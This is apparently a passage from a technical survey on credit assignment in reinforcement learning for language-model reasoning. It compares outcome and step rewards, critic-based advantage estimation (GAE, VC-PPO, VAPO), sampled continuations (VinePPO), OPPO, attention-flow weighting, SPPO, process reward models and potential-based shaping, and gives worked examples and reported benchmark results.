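In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) analyze chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. They find that the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update is proportional to the batch size times the success rate. If the success rate falls exponentially with the length of the chain, the batch has to grow exponentially to compensate. The required batch grows only linearly with a curriculum that starts with short chains and lengthens them only after the model has mastered the current length. Rewarding each correct step has the same effect. Their proof assumes that each depth in the chain uses separate parameters and that the model doesn't forget what it learned at shorter lengths.

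Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, study problems with n intermediate results, each of which the policy reaches with probability p once its prerequisites are in place. With an outcome reward, they find that the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p^(n/2). This agrees with the result of Motwani and colleagues, whose ratio is defined as the square of this one. If the policy earns a reward on reaching each intermediate result, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n under some regularity conditions. It stays constant when each result depends on the previous one, and it can improve with n when the results are independent.

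The experiments broadly fit this picture. Motwani and colleagues chained grade-school problems together and tested a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 82.8% of them individually. If errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of two-problem chains, 56.7% of three-problem chains and about 39% of five-problem chains. It actually solved 35.1%, 20.1% and 3.6%. Assuming a fixed p therefore overestimates the accuracy of this model, which probably also loses track of intermediate values.

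Training only on five-problem chains lowered accuracy on them to 1.5%, while the curriculum raised it to 9.8%. The weak signal from rare successes is a plausible reason for this difference, but it may not be the only one. Training on a uniform mixture of all five lengths gave 0% accuracy on five-problem chains, even though the mixture included single problems that the model usually solved.

Fu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic math problems of three sizes, using the same number of training tokens for each method. On the smallest problems (n = 8), accuracy was 68.4% with the outcome reward and 65.2% with a dense reward for intermediate results. Accuracy was 8.4% and 41.5%, respectively, at n = 16, and 9.1% and 19.1% at n = 24. The dense reward gave higher accuracy only on the longer problems, as the theory predicts. However, it came from a judging model that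 compared each response with a reference solution, so part of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from finer credit assignment.

### When outcome rewards are almost as good

These results seem to conflict with a theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They prove that learning from outcome rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, as the number of steps H grows. (The same paper proves that a policy's advantages can serve as step rewards.)

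They consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts, or trajectories, all from one policy. Each trajectory comes with only the total of its step rewards. The learner wants to evaluate or find a different policy, which is possible only if the data cover what that policy would do. The coverage coefficient C makes this precise:

C = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of (chance that the new policy visits s and takes a) / (chance that the data policy does)

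A stricter condition would compare the probabilities of entire trajectories. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, and the state records only the step number. The data policy picks actions at random, and the new policy always picks the first. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the data policy's is at most 2 for every state and action, so C = 2. But for the trajectory that takes the first action at every step, the ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.

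Process supervision, which gives a reward at every step, needs only the milder condition. Many researchers expected outcome supervision to need the stricter one. Jia and colleagues show that the milder condition is enough for both. Their method fits a model of the step rewards so that its predictions add up to the recorded totals, and then passes those predictions to any algorithm that expects step rewards. When the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to

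√( H³ C log(|𝓡| / δ) / n )

Here n is the number of trajectories, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires at most eight times as much data for the same error, if the other quantities stay fixed.

The proof rules out a fitted model whose step errors cancel in the recorded totals but not under a new policy. Such a model might overrate step 3 by 0.3 and underrate step 7 by 0.3, matching every recorded total, but a new policy might take only one of these steps. The proof relies on states that many trajectories pass through. What happens after such a state doesn't depend on how the trajectory got there, so if the accumulated error differed between routes into the state, later errors couldn't reliably cancel it, and the model would fit the totals badly. A model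 that fits well must therefore have nearly the same accumulated error on all common routes into the state.

States without this property must be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often. It therefore spends nearly all its time in states where the accumulated error is almost fixed, so its total error stays small. The argument accounts for the difference between the policies one state at a time, which avoids the exponential ratio for whole trajectories.

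### Why the results are compatible

The theorem treats coverage as given, but in the chain of forks, coverage gets exponentially worse as the number of forks grows. Suppose the data policy gets each of 50 forks right 90% of the time, and the new policy always gets them right. The new policy always reaches the last fork and chooses correctly there, whereas the data policy does so on average only once in 194 attempts. C is therefore at least 194. The theorem implies that outcome rewards are not much worse than step rewards for a given C, but it doesn't guarantee that learning from either takes little data.

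For a language model, the state is the prefix, so once two responses differ, they never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the milder condition then essentially reduces to the stricter one, because the last state contains the entire response. The theorem would be more useful if many prefixes were interchangeable. Fu and colleagues assume something like this when they treat two proofs of the same lemma as reaching the same point. This assumption seems reasonable for mathematics, but a model may still continue differently after a clumsy proof than after a clean one.

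The two analyses also make different comparisons. Jia and colleagues compare seeing only the total reward with seeing the step rewards that add up to it. When the only reward is a final correct-or-incorrect score, every earlier step reward is zero, so revealing the step rewards adds nothing. But in the chain model, a signal that showed whether each choice was right would add information that the final score lacks. The figure of 19,300 continuations is also for measuring one fork in isolation, while the theorem allows the learner to fit one reward model to all its data. A trained critic may likewise benefit from similar forks in other problems.

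### Where outcome rewards are exponentially worse

Later papers identify conditions under which the equivalence holds or fails. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to a learner that collects its own data. If some fixed distribution covers every policy under consideration, and the learner's models of values and rewards are rich enough, learning from outcome rewards requires only about H times as many attempts as learning from step rewards. They also construct two-step problems in which the reward depends on d unknown parameters through a nonlinear function. A learner can solve these problems in a number of attempts proportional to d² with step rewards, but needs a number exponential in d with outcome rewards. Since the problems have only two steps, long reasoning doesn't explain this gap.

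Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find a gap that does grow with length. Returning to recorded data, they first confirm that outcome rewards are only moderately worse when the score is a sum of step rewards. With outcome rewards, the required number of trajectories grows as H⁴, against a lower bound of H³ for step rewards. (They let the total reward grow with H, so these powers are not directly comparable with the H³ above.) But if the score is 1 only when every step succeeds, any method may need a number of trajectories proportional to 2ᴴ, even if C is at most 2 and nothing about the environment is random.

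A combination lock with H binary digits illustrates the problem. If the data consist of random attempts, each digit is right half the time, so C = 2. With feedback on every digit, a learner can work out the code from a few attempts. If the only feedback is whether the lock opened, only one attempt in 2ᴴ is useful. For H = 20, Ren and Xie's bound implies that, in the worst case, a learner needs at least about 260,000 trajectories to come within 1/8 of the best possible success rate.

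This does not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because the score here is a product of step rewards, not a sum. One could turn it into a sum by having the state record whether every digit so far is right and giving the whole reward at the last step. A language model's prefix contains this kind of information. But random attempts would then reach the last step with every digit right only about once in 2ᴴ tries, so C would be about 2ᴴ.

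## Estimating the value of each prefix

A token's advantage is the difference between the values of two neighboring prefixes, so estimating those values is enough to divide the outcome reward among the tokens. PPO trains a critic to predict them. Each prediction takes little compute but may be wrong. The alternative is to generate continuations from a prefix and count how many succeed. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy and takes a lot of compute.

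### Generalized advantage estimation

There are two ways to compute a token's credit from a critic's predictions, V̂. The first is the difference between neighboring predictions, V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), which has little noise but includes any error the critic makes. The second, PPO's basic version, is R − V̂(sₜ). It uses the critic only as a baseline, so the critic's errors can't bias the update, but the credit also includes the effects of every later token.

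Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two, using a setting λ between 0 and 1. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each token,

δₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

with R in place of V̂(sₜ₊₁) at the last token. It then adds the current and later changes with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Setting λ = 0 leaves only the difference between neighboring predictions. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, as in the telescoping identity, which leaves R − V̂(sₜ). For values in between, collecting the terms shows where the credit comes from. If m tokens follow token t,

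Âₜ = (1 − λ)[V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λV̂(sₜ₊₂) + λ²V̂(sₜ₊₃) + …] + λᵐR − V̂(sₜ)

The weights on the later predictions and on R add up to 1, so the formula compares the current prediction with a weighted average of what came afterwards. The actual reward has a weight of only λᵐ in that average:

| Tokens until the end | Weight of R at λ = 0.95 | At λ = 0.99 | At λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
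| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻²² | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.00005 |

At the common setting of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets almost no direct information from the reward. If the critic is exact, this does no harm, because the value of the next prefix already reflects the likely outcome. But suppose a token 2,000 places before the end raises the true chance of success from 40% to 70%, and the critic predicts 0.5 for every prefix until the last 50 tokens. The token's credit is then practically zero, whether or not the response succeeds. At λ = 1 it would get +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure, which is noisy but averages +0.2 because the response succeeds 70% of the time. (The true advantage is +0.3; the critic's constant error shifts the credit of every alternative token by the same amount.)

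A low λ is still useful because it also removes noise. If the critic is exact and all tokens are equally variable, the credit has the variance of about 10 tokens at λ = 0.95, since 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … = 10.3, and the variance of the whole remaining response at λ = 1.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

PPO with these settings failed badly on long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. Early in training, responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME fell. The verifier checked only the final answer and did not obviously favor short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

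Yuan and colleagues found one problem in how they had initialized the critic. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both networks read text and output a single number. But a reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its predicted value therefore rises over the course of any response, good or bad, so each token appears to improve the response. This inflated the credit of early tokens the most, which Yuan and colleagues blame for the shorter responses.

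The second cause was the critic's training. PPO trains the critic toward the target V̂(sₜ) + Âₜ. At λ = 1, this target is R. At λ = 0.95, it consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions for the next few dozen tokens, except near the end of the response. The reward then affects early predictions only indirectly, over many rounds of training.

Their repaired version, VC-PPO, changes both. Before training the policy, VC-PPO generates responses with the policy frozen and trains the critic on their actual outcomes. During policy training, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. Pretraining the critic also stopped the collapse in response length, which supports the explanation.

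After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Accuracy may have dropped at 150 steps because the critic began to overfit. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as learning first the right range of values and then which tokens are better than others.

They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The critic may tolerate noise better than the policy because it fits an average to many noisy outcomes. The ablation without separate lambdas also scored 29.4%, so it is probably the same run, with λ = 1 for both. If so, it shows only that the policy benefits from a λ below 1, not that the critic needs λ = 1.

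Yuan and colleagues argue that a separately trained critic adds no bias to the policy's update, whatever the critic predicts. Their derivation correctly drops the current prediction, V̂(sₜ), as a baseline. But the later predictions remain in the formula and depend on the token the policy chose, so errors in them can still bias the credit at λ = 0.95.

### Matching lambda to the length of the response

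Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, built on this work. They kept critic pretraining and separate lambdas, and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response. The GAE weights add up to 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of tokens over which the credit looks ahead. Setting this to a fixed fraction α of the response gives

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With their choice of α = 0.05, λ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000.

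This widens the window, but the reward R still has almost no direct weight on the early tokens. Its weight on the first token is (1 − 1/(αl))ˡ, which is close to e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, at any length. Credit for early tokens still depends on the critic, so the method can work only if training the critic with λ = 1 has made its predictions at those tokens informative.

On the same 32-billion-parameter base model, the full method scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for plain PPO and 50% for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO without a critic. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60% to 61%. Removing one change at a time gave these scores:

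| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60% |
| Without adapting λ to length | 45% |
| Without separate lambdas | 33% |
| Without critic pretraining | 11% |

Removing the three changes to value estimation caused the three largest drops in score, but removing a fourth change, looser clipping, lowered the score to 46%, almost as large a drop as removing the adaptive λ. The gap between *VAPO* and DAPO is harder to interpret because *VAPO* also added an imitation loss on correct responses, and it scored 54% without that loss.

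### Counting successful continuations

A trained critic is unnecessary if the policy can simply finish the response many times from a given prefix. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, did this during training. They split each response into steps at line breaks or punctuation, fed the text up to each step back into the current policy and generated K continuations, normally nine. The estimated value is the share that reach the right answer, and the advantage of a step is the difference between the estimates after and before it:

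V̂(s) = (successful continuations from s) / K

Â(step) = V̂(prefix after the step) − V̂(prefix before the step)

After the last step, the reward R replaces the first estimate. Every token in the step gets the same credit, and the rest of PPO is unchanged. The continuations serve only to estimate values and don't train the policy directly.

Zhang describes the method's advantage as R − V̂(s), but the paper uses the difference between two value estimates. Both versions of the advantage are unbiased for any number of continuations K, apart from small effects of feeding text back in, but they differ in noise. If both true values are near 0.5 and K = 9 for each prefix, the standard deviation is 0.24 for the difference and 0.53 for R − V̂(s). Even 0.24 is large when most steps have advantages near zero, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per prefix. The noise shrinks as the values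 approach 0 or 1.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. A response with ten equal steps needs 90 continuations, which together contain about 50 times as many tokens as the response. If the response is ten times as long with steps of the same size, it needs ten times as many continuations and each is about ten times as long, so the number of generated tokens grows almost a hundredfold. Kazemnejad and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens. At that length, each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, the larger model reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller model in about one-third. Both also ended with higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on grade-school and competition problems, and raising K from 1 to 3 to 9 improved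 the smaller model's results.

Zhang describes two related methods that reuse continuations. SPO divides a response into segments and compares the outcomes of responses that share a prefix. TEMPO branches at selected points and passes the final rewards back up the resulting tree, so one continuation can help estimate several earlier values. Reusing continuations saves computation but makes credit coarser or, in TEMPO's case, adds some approximation.

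### How wrong are trained critics?

Kazemnejad and colleagues also used sampling to check the accuracy of PPO's critic. They generated 256 continuations from each of many prefixes and treated each prefix's success rate as its true value, with a standard error of at most 0.03. The share of critic predictions within 0.05 of this value rose to about 65% during training, while estimates from nine continuations were that close 70% to 90% of the time.

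The second figure suggests that most outcomes were already nearly certain. When the true value is exactly 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations cannot fall within 0.05 of it, because the closest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from prefixes that nearly always or nearly never lead to success.

In a second test, the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same prefix. For most of training it did little better than chance. Yet its explained variance, the usual measure of how well a critic is trained, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one on the same problem. Yuan and colleagues used explained variance, along with the loss, to decide when their critic was ready, so those measurements don't show that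 it had learned to compare steps. The improvement in the policy is better evidence for VC-PPO.

The two papers' results for λ also differ. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best for PPO, while Yuan and colleagues found that 1 worked much worse than 0.95 or 0.99. This could be because the responses in the first paper were shorter, which leaves less noise to remove. The pretrained critic in the second paper could also explain the difference, since a better critic makes it safer to rely on predictions.

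### Reading values from the model's probabilities

*OPPO*, the method whose formula related evidence of success to advantage, estimates values without a critic or extra continuations. It uses the same ratio, a token's probability in successful responses divided by its probability in failed ones, which is ρ here to keep it apart from the λ in GAE. Given a starting value and every ρ, a running product gives the value of each prefix:

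V̂ₜ₊₁ / (1 − V̂ₜ₊₁) = ρₜ × V̂ₜ / (1 − V̂ₜ)

The method estimates the starting value from a group of responses to the same prompt. If 3 of 8 succeed, the value is (3 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.4, where the added constants keep it from being exactly 0 or 1. A token with ρ = 2 then doubles the odds from 0.67 to 1.33, which raises the value from 0.40 to 0.57 and gives the token an advantage of +0.17.

Nobody knows ρ, so it has to be estimated. Li and colleagues approximate a token's probability in successful responses by the probability a model gives it when shown the correct answer. For failed responses, they use the token's ordinary probability, without the answer. This second approximation can be poor. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.3 in successful responses and 0.1 in failed ones, and the chance of success is one half. The true ratio is 3 and the true advantage is +0.25. The token's ordinary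 probability is 0.2, so the method estimates a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of only +0.10. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this error is largest when the chance of success is near one half, which is also where credit matters most.

The method keeps the sizes of the resulting advantages but makes them all positive in a correct response and all negative in a wrong one. In the earlier three-token response, advantages of +0.3, −0.5 and +0.8 would become +0.3, +0.5 and +0.8, so the harmful second token would get more credit than the helpful first one.

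This may not average out as it does with uniform credit. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.9, and the policy chooses between a token that leads to success 60% of the time and one that leads to success 95% of the time. Their advantages are −0.3 and +0.05. After the change of signs, the worse token's advantage averages 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.06 and the better one's averages 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.05) = +0.045, so training would favor the worse token.

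Without the change of signs, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%. Tokens related to the correct answer can look like signs of success even in a wrong response, and training without the change reinforced them. This suggests that the estimated advantages are too unreliable to use with their original signs.

The full method, using the policy's own probabilities, added 35% to the time per training step. Using a 32-billion-parameter model to estimate ρ raised the AIME score to 51.3% and the added time to 95%, but it brought in knowledge from a stronger model. The absolute scores are uncertain, since an appendix gives 26.7% for GRPO and 31.7% for the self-scored version on what appears to be the same test. On MATH problems, accuracy for responses longer than 1,024 tokens was 62.8% with the method and 52.0% with GRPO. For responses of up to 256 tokens, it was 89.2%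 with the method and 88.5% with GRPO.

### Weighting tokens by entropy or attention

Some methods don't estimate values. They keep GRPO's credit and multiply it by a larger number at tokens that look important. A common sign of importance is high entropy, which means the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Like the screen for forks, high entropy shows only that a choice *could* matter.

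Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, use attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Their method, FlowTracer, treats each token as a point in a network and the attention between two tokens as the strength of their connection. It first works backward from the answer to find how strongly each token connects to it, directly or through others:

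h(i) = Σₖ W(i, k) h(k)

W(i, k) is the attention weight from a later token k to token i, and h is 1 at the endpoint behind the answer. The method then sends one unit of flow from the prompt toward the answer, dividing it at each token i in proportion to W(i, k) h(k). For example, suppose the attention weights from tokens A and B to an earlier token are 0.2 and 0.6, and h is 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B. The products are 0.10 and 0.03, so 77% of the flow leaving that token goes through A, even though B has the larger attention weight. The 40% of tokens with the most flow get 1.5 times the usual credit.

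Dong and colleagues tested whether these tokens affect the answer by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens in grade-school solutions. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5% when they blocked random ones and 14.9% when they blocked low-flow ones. This shows that the model uses information stored at high-flow tokens, but not that writing a different token there would have changed the chance of success, which is what advantage measures. For example, a line break may hold a summary of the preceding step even if the model had no real alternative to writing it.

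They compared several weighting rules in the same training setup. These are average scores on five sets of math problems for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Tokens with extra weight | Limit of about 1,000 tokens | Limit of about 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 39.4% | 50.3% |
| Random | 39.6% | 50.9% |
| High entropy | 40.5% | 49.2% |
| High attention | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| High attention flow | 43.4% | 52.5% |

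Entropy helped slightly with short responses and hurt with long ones. Flow did best in both cases and added at most 4.5% to the training time. For another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports identical scores for random and high-entropy tokens on every test. This looks like a copying error and is a reason for caution about the baselines.

Other results from the paper suggest that flow is a useful heuristic rather than an estimate of advantage. On a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 37.1% and the full method scored 39.4%. Giving extra weight only to punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens produced most of that gain, with a score of 38.8%. Weighting tokens in proportion to their flow reduced the score to 28.7%, and tripling the credit of high-flow tokens reduced it to 29.7%.

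Entropy weights have a theoretical advantage over flow weights. Entropy depends only on the prefix, not on the token the policy chooses next, so multiplying the credit by it changes how much each prefix counts, but the average credit at each prefix still favors the better tokens. Flow depends on the rest of the response, including the answer, so it can correlate with the outcome in ways that distort the comparison between tokens.

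### The case for one baseline per prompt

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for abandoning token-level values. They plotted a critic's predictions along correct and incorrect responses and found that the curves overlapped through most of the reasoning, separating only near the end. In their view, the critic assigns credit according to a token's position rather than its contribution. SPPO therefore trains a critic to predict only the value of the prompt, and gives every token in a response the same credit, R − V̂(s₁). This resembles GRPO, but it needs only one response per prompt because the baseline comes from a network instead of a group of responses.

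On five sets of math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0% before training, 44.1% after PPO, 47.1% after GRPO and 48.1% after SPPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.5% before training, 56.4% after PPO, 57.4% after GRPO and 58.1% after SPPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic worked at least as well for the larger model (58.6%), which suggests that judging the difficulty of a problem is much easier than judging steps. Training PPO's token-level critic with SPPO's loss function didn't help, so the loss alone can't explain SPPO's advantage. SPPO also matched or beat PPO on five simulated control tasks with a single reward at the end.

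The critic's baseline is far from exact. On 200 prompts, the correlation between predicted and measured success rates was 0.64, and the critic predicted about 0.5 for prompts that the policy almost never solved. These errors add noise but not bias. Every failed response to such a prompt gets a credit of about −0.5 per token, when an exact baseline would give it nearly zero.

The plots of the critic's predictions are weaker evidence than they seem because they don't show the true values. If the outcome is undecided until late in a response, the curves should overlap. Credit should also shrink near the end of a correct response once the answer is settled. Kazemnejad and colleagues provide the missing comparison with true values. Their experiments partly support Wang and colleagues, since the critic could barely rank alternative steps. They also found that the critic's errors grew later in the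 response. Both findings can be true if the critic keeps predicting middling values after the outcome has been decided and adjusts only when the answer appears.

Token-level values can still be useful when they are estimated better. VinePPO changed only the value estimates in PPO and got better results. Wang and colleagues compared SPPO with PPO at λ = 1, the policy setting that did worst in VC-PPO's tests, but not with VC-PPO or VAPO. Their results are good evidence against using an unmodified critic on long responses, but they don't show whether SPPO would beat PPO with an improved critic.

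Wang and colleagues also describe SPPO as solving the credit assignment problem, with a variance that doesn't depend on length. The variance of the single number R − V̂(s₁) doesn't depend on length, but the variance of the update does, because irrelevant tokens still add noise to it.

### Comparing the errors

| Method | Estimates the advantage? | Bias | Noise | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
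| One baseline per prompt (GRPO, SPPO) | Only after averaging over many responses | None from uniform credit | High; includes the effects of all other tokens | A group of responses, or a critic for prompts |
| Critic with λ = 1 | Yes | None, even if the critic is wrong | High; includes all later tokens | A critic, often as large as the policy |
| Critic with λ < 1 (VC-PPO, VAPO) | Yes | Wherever the critic misjudges later prefixes | Lower | The same, plus pretraining |
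| Sampled continuations (VinePPO) | Yes, for each step | None, apart from effects of feeding text back in | Variance falls in proportion to 1/K | Grows with roughly the square of length |
| Probability ratios (OPPO) | Its size only; the sign comes from the outcome | From both approximations and from the change of signs | No sampling noise within a response | 35% more time per step |
| Entropy or attention weights | No | Changes which tokens count most | Similar to uniform credit | Little |

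Averaging over more examples reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a critic misjudges the advantage of a certain kind of step by 0.1, while nine continuations give an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.24. For a single step, the critic is usually closer to the truth. Over 100 independent examples of that kind of step, the average of the continuation estimates has a standard error of about 0.024, while the critic is still off by 0.1 unless further training corrects it.

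## Step scores as rewards

Critics and sampled continuations divide one outcome reward among the tokens that led to it. A process reward model scores each step of a response, and training uses these scores as new rewards. Even accurate scores can make bad rewards, because training normally adds rewards up over the response, and the response with the highest total may not be the best one.

### Where the scores come from

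The oldest source of step scores is human labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, and used the labels up to the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A model trained on these labels predicts the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. The researchers generated 100 solutions to each of 234 new exam questions and kept the highest-scoring solution to each. The chosen solution had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when a model trained on final answers did the scoring and 61.3% for a majority vote.

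Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, although people often cite this result in favor of training with step rewards. Selecting among finished solutions from a fixed model only requires the scores to rank them. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise its scores, so the scores also have to be reliable for responses unlike any the scoring model has seen.

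Human labels are expensive, so later methods such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM label a step by sampling continuations and checking how many reach the right answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls such a label effectively a Q-value. A policy's Q-function gives the expected reward after taking a given action in a given state. For text, the Q-value of a step is the value of the prefix that ends with it.

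Implicit process reward models need only a right-or-wrong label for each whole response. They compare two language models, one in training and one fixed as a reference, and score a token by

β log [ π_trained(yₜ | sₜ) / π_reference(yₜ | sₜ) ]

where β is a constant. The token scores add up to β times the log-ratio for the whole response, and training fits that total to the outcome label. With β = 1, a token whose probability is 0.3 under the trained model and 0.2 under the reference scores log 1.5 = 0.41. A method called PRIME uses such scores in reinforcement learning and keeps updating the scoring model as the policy changes. The outcome label constrains only the total, though, so it gives little direct guidance on how to divide that total among the tokens.

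Finally, a general model can be prompted to judge steps, which now works better than most specialized training. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 79.4 out of 100 for a prompted GPT-5.4. A 7-billion-parameter model scores 56.5 after training on the human labels and 28.9 after training on continuation labels, and a 4-billion-parameter implicit model scores 41.5. Training on continuation labels leads to a low score because the test measures whether steps are correct, while the labels measure the chance of success.

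### Why adding up scores goes wrong

In the simplest setup, each step's score becomes a reward at the step's last token. A token's credit is the sum of all rewards from that token on, minus a baseline, so the policy learns to maximize the total score of the response.

Suppose a process reward model scores the six steps of one response at 0.8 each and the three steps of another at 0.9 each. The prompt alone has a score of 0.5.

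| Rule | Six steps at 0.8 | Three steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the changes in score | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The longer response has the higher sum although every one of its steps is worse. This can happen even when every score is correct, because each additional step with a positive score raises the total. A policy can therefore gain 0.8 by restating what it has just written.

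Using the logarithm of each score, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reverses the bias. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so every extra step lowers the total. Six steps scored 0.9 each total −0.63, while three total −0.32.

### Rewarding differences in potential

Rewarding changes in score avoids both biases because the changes telescope, as the advantages of a response do. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that rewards of this form, known as potential-based shaping, leave the best policy unchanged. The proof takes a few lines for text generation without discounting.

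Let the potential Φ(s) be any number that depends only on the prefix s, with Φ = 0 for every finished response. In addition to the outcome reward, give each step the reward

F = Φ(prefix after the step) − Φ(prefix before the step)

Over a response of T steps, these extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_T)] = −Φ(s₁)

The total reward is therefore R − Φ(s₁). The second term depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This holds even if Φ is a very poor estimate of the chance of success.

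Starting the same sum at step t gives −Φ(sₜ), so the credit of that step is R − Φ(sₜ). A critic that predicts Φ gives the same credit when λ = 1. Potential-based shaping therefore adds only a baseline when credit includes all later rewards, which can reduce noise but doesn't change the expected update. With λ below 1, the credit relies more on Φ as a prediction of later reward, and errors in Φ can bias the update.

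Two conditions are easy to break. First, the potential has to return to zero at the end. It doesn't in the table above, so the totals of 0.3 and 0.4 depend on the last score. If the final drop to zero were included, both responses would total R − 0.5, and their totals could differ only through the verifier's reward, R.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derive their step reward from potential-based shaping but omit this final drop. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the response is still on track after t steps is then

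S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

They use log S(t) as the potential, which makes the reward of each step log(1 − h(t)). Without an outcome reward, the total reward is log S(T), the logarithm of the model's own estimate of success. The shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that maximizing this total maximizes the true success rate, even if every estimate is exact. For example, if one approach always leads to a response with S = 0.5 and another leads to 0.9 or 0.2 equally often, the second succeeds more often (55% against 50%) but has a lower average logarithm (−0.86 against −0.69).

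The method nevertheless did well in practice. Zhang, Shan and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model without reference answers. The model averaged 48.5% on six sets of math problems, compared with 36.9% for a model trained on ordinary step scores and 43.7% for one trained on a verifier's outcome reward. Part of this lead comes from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. The model solved 13, while a version trained with the verifier's reward as well solved 10.

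The second condition is that the step rewards and the outcome reward use the same discount. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount γₖ that depends on length. If γₖ is below 1 and the outcome reward is undiscounted, the potentials no longer cancel, and each step incurs a penalty of (1 − γₖ) times the potential it reaches. This penalty may be useful, since *SHAPE* reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens, but it changes the training objective.

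### The advantage of any policy, but not its Q-function

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, who compared outcome and step rewards in their equivalence theorem, also prove that the advantages of any policy μ are valid step rewards. μ can be an old version of the model, a different model or a bad policy.

For text, using the advantages of μ as step rewards is potential-based shaping with Φ equal to V^μ, the value of a prefix when μ continues from it. These advantages add up to R − V^μ(s₁) along a response, whichever policy generated it. The expected total for a policy π is therefore J(π) − J(μ), so maximizing it over π also maximizes J(π).

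The guarantee is weaker when the advantages are estimated. If the estimates have mean squared error ε, the proof bounds the loss in expected reward by 2H√(Cε) plus any loss from imperfect training, where H is the number of steps and C measures how well the data cover other policies. With 20 steps, perfect coverage (C = 1) and a typical error of only 0.01 per step, the first term is 0.4.

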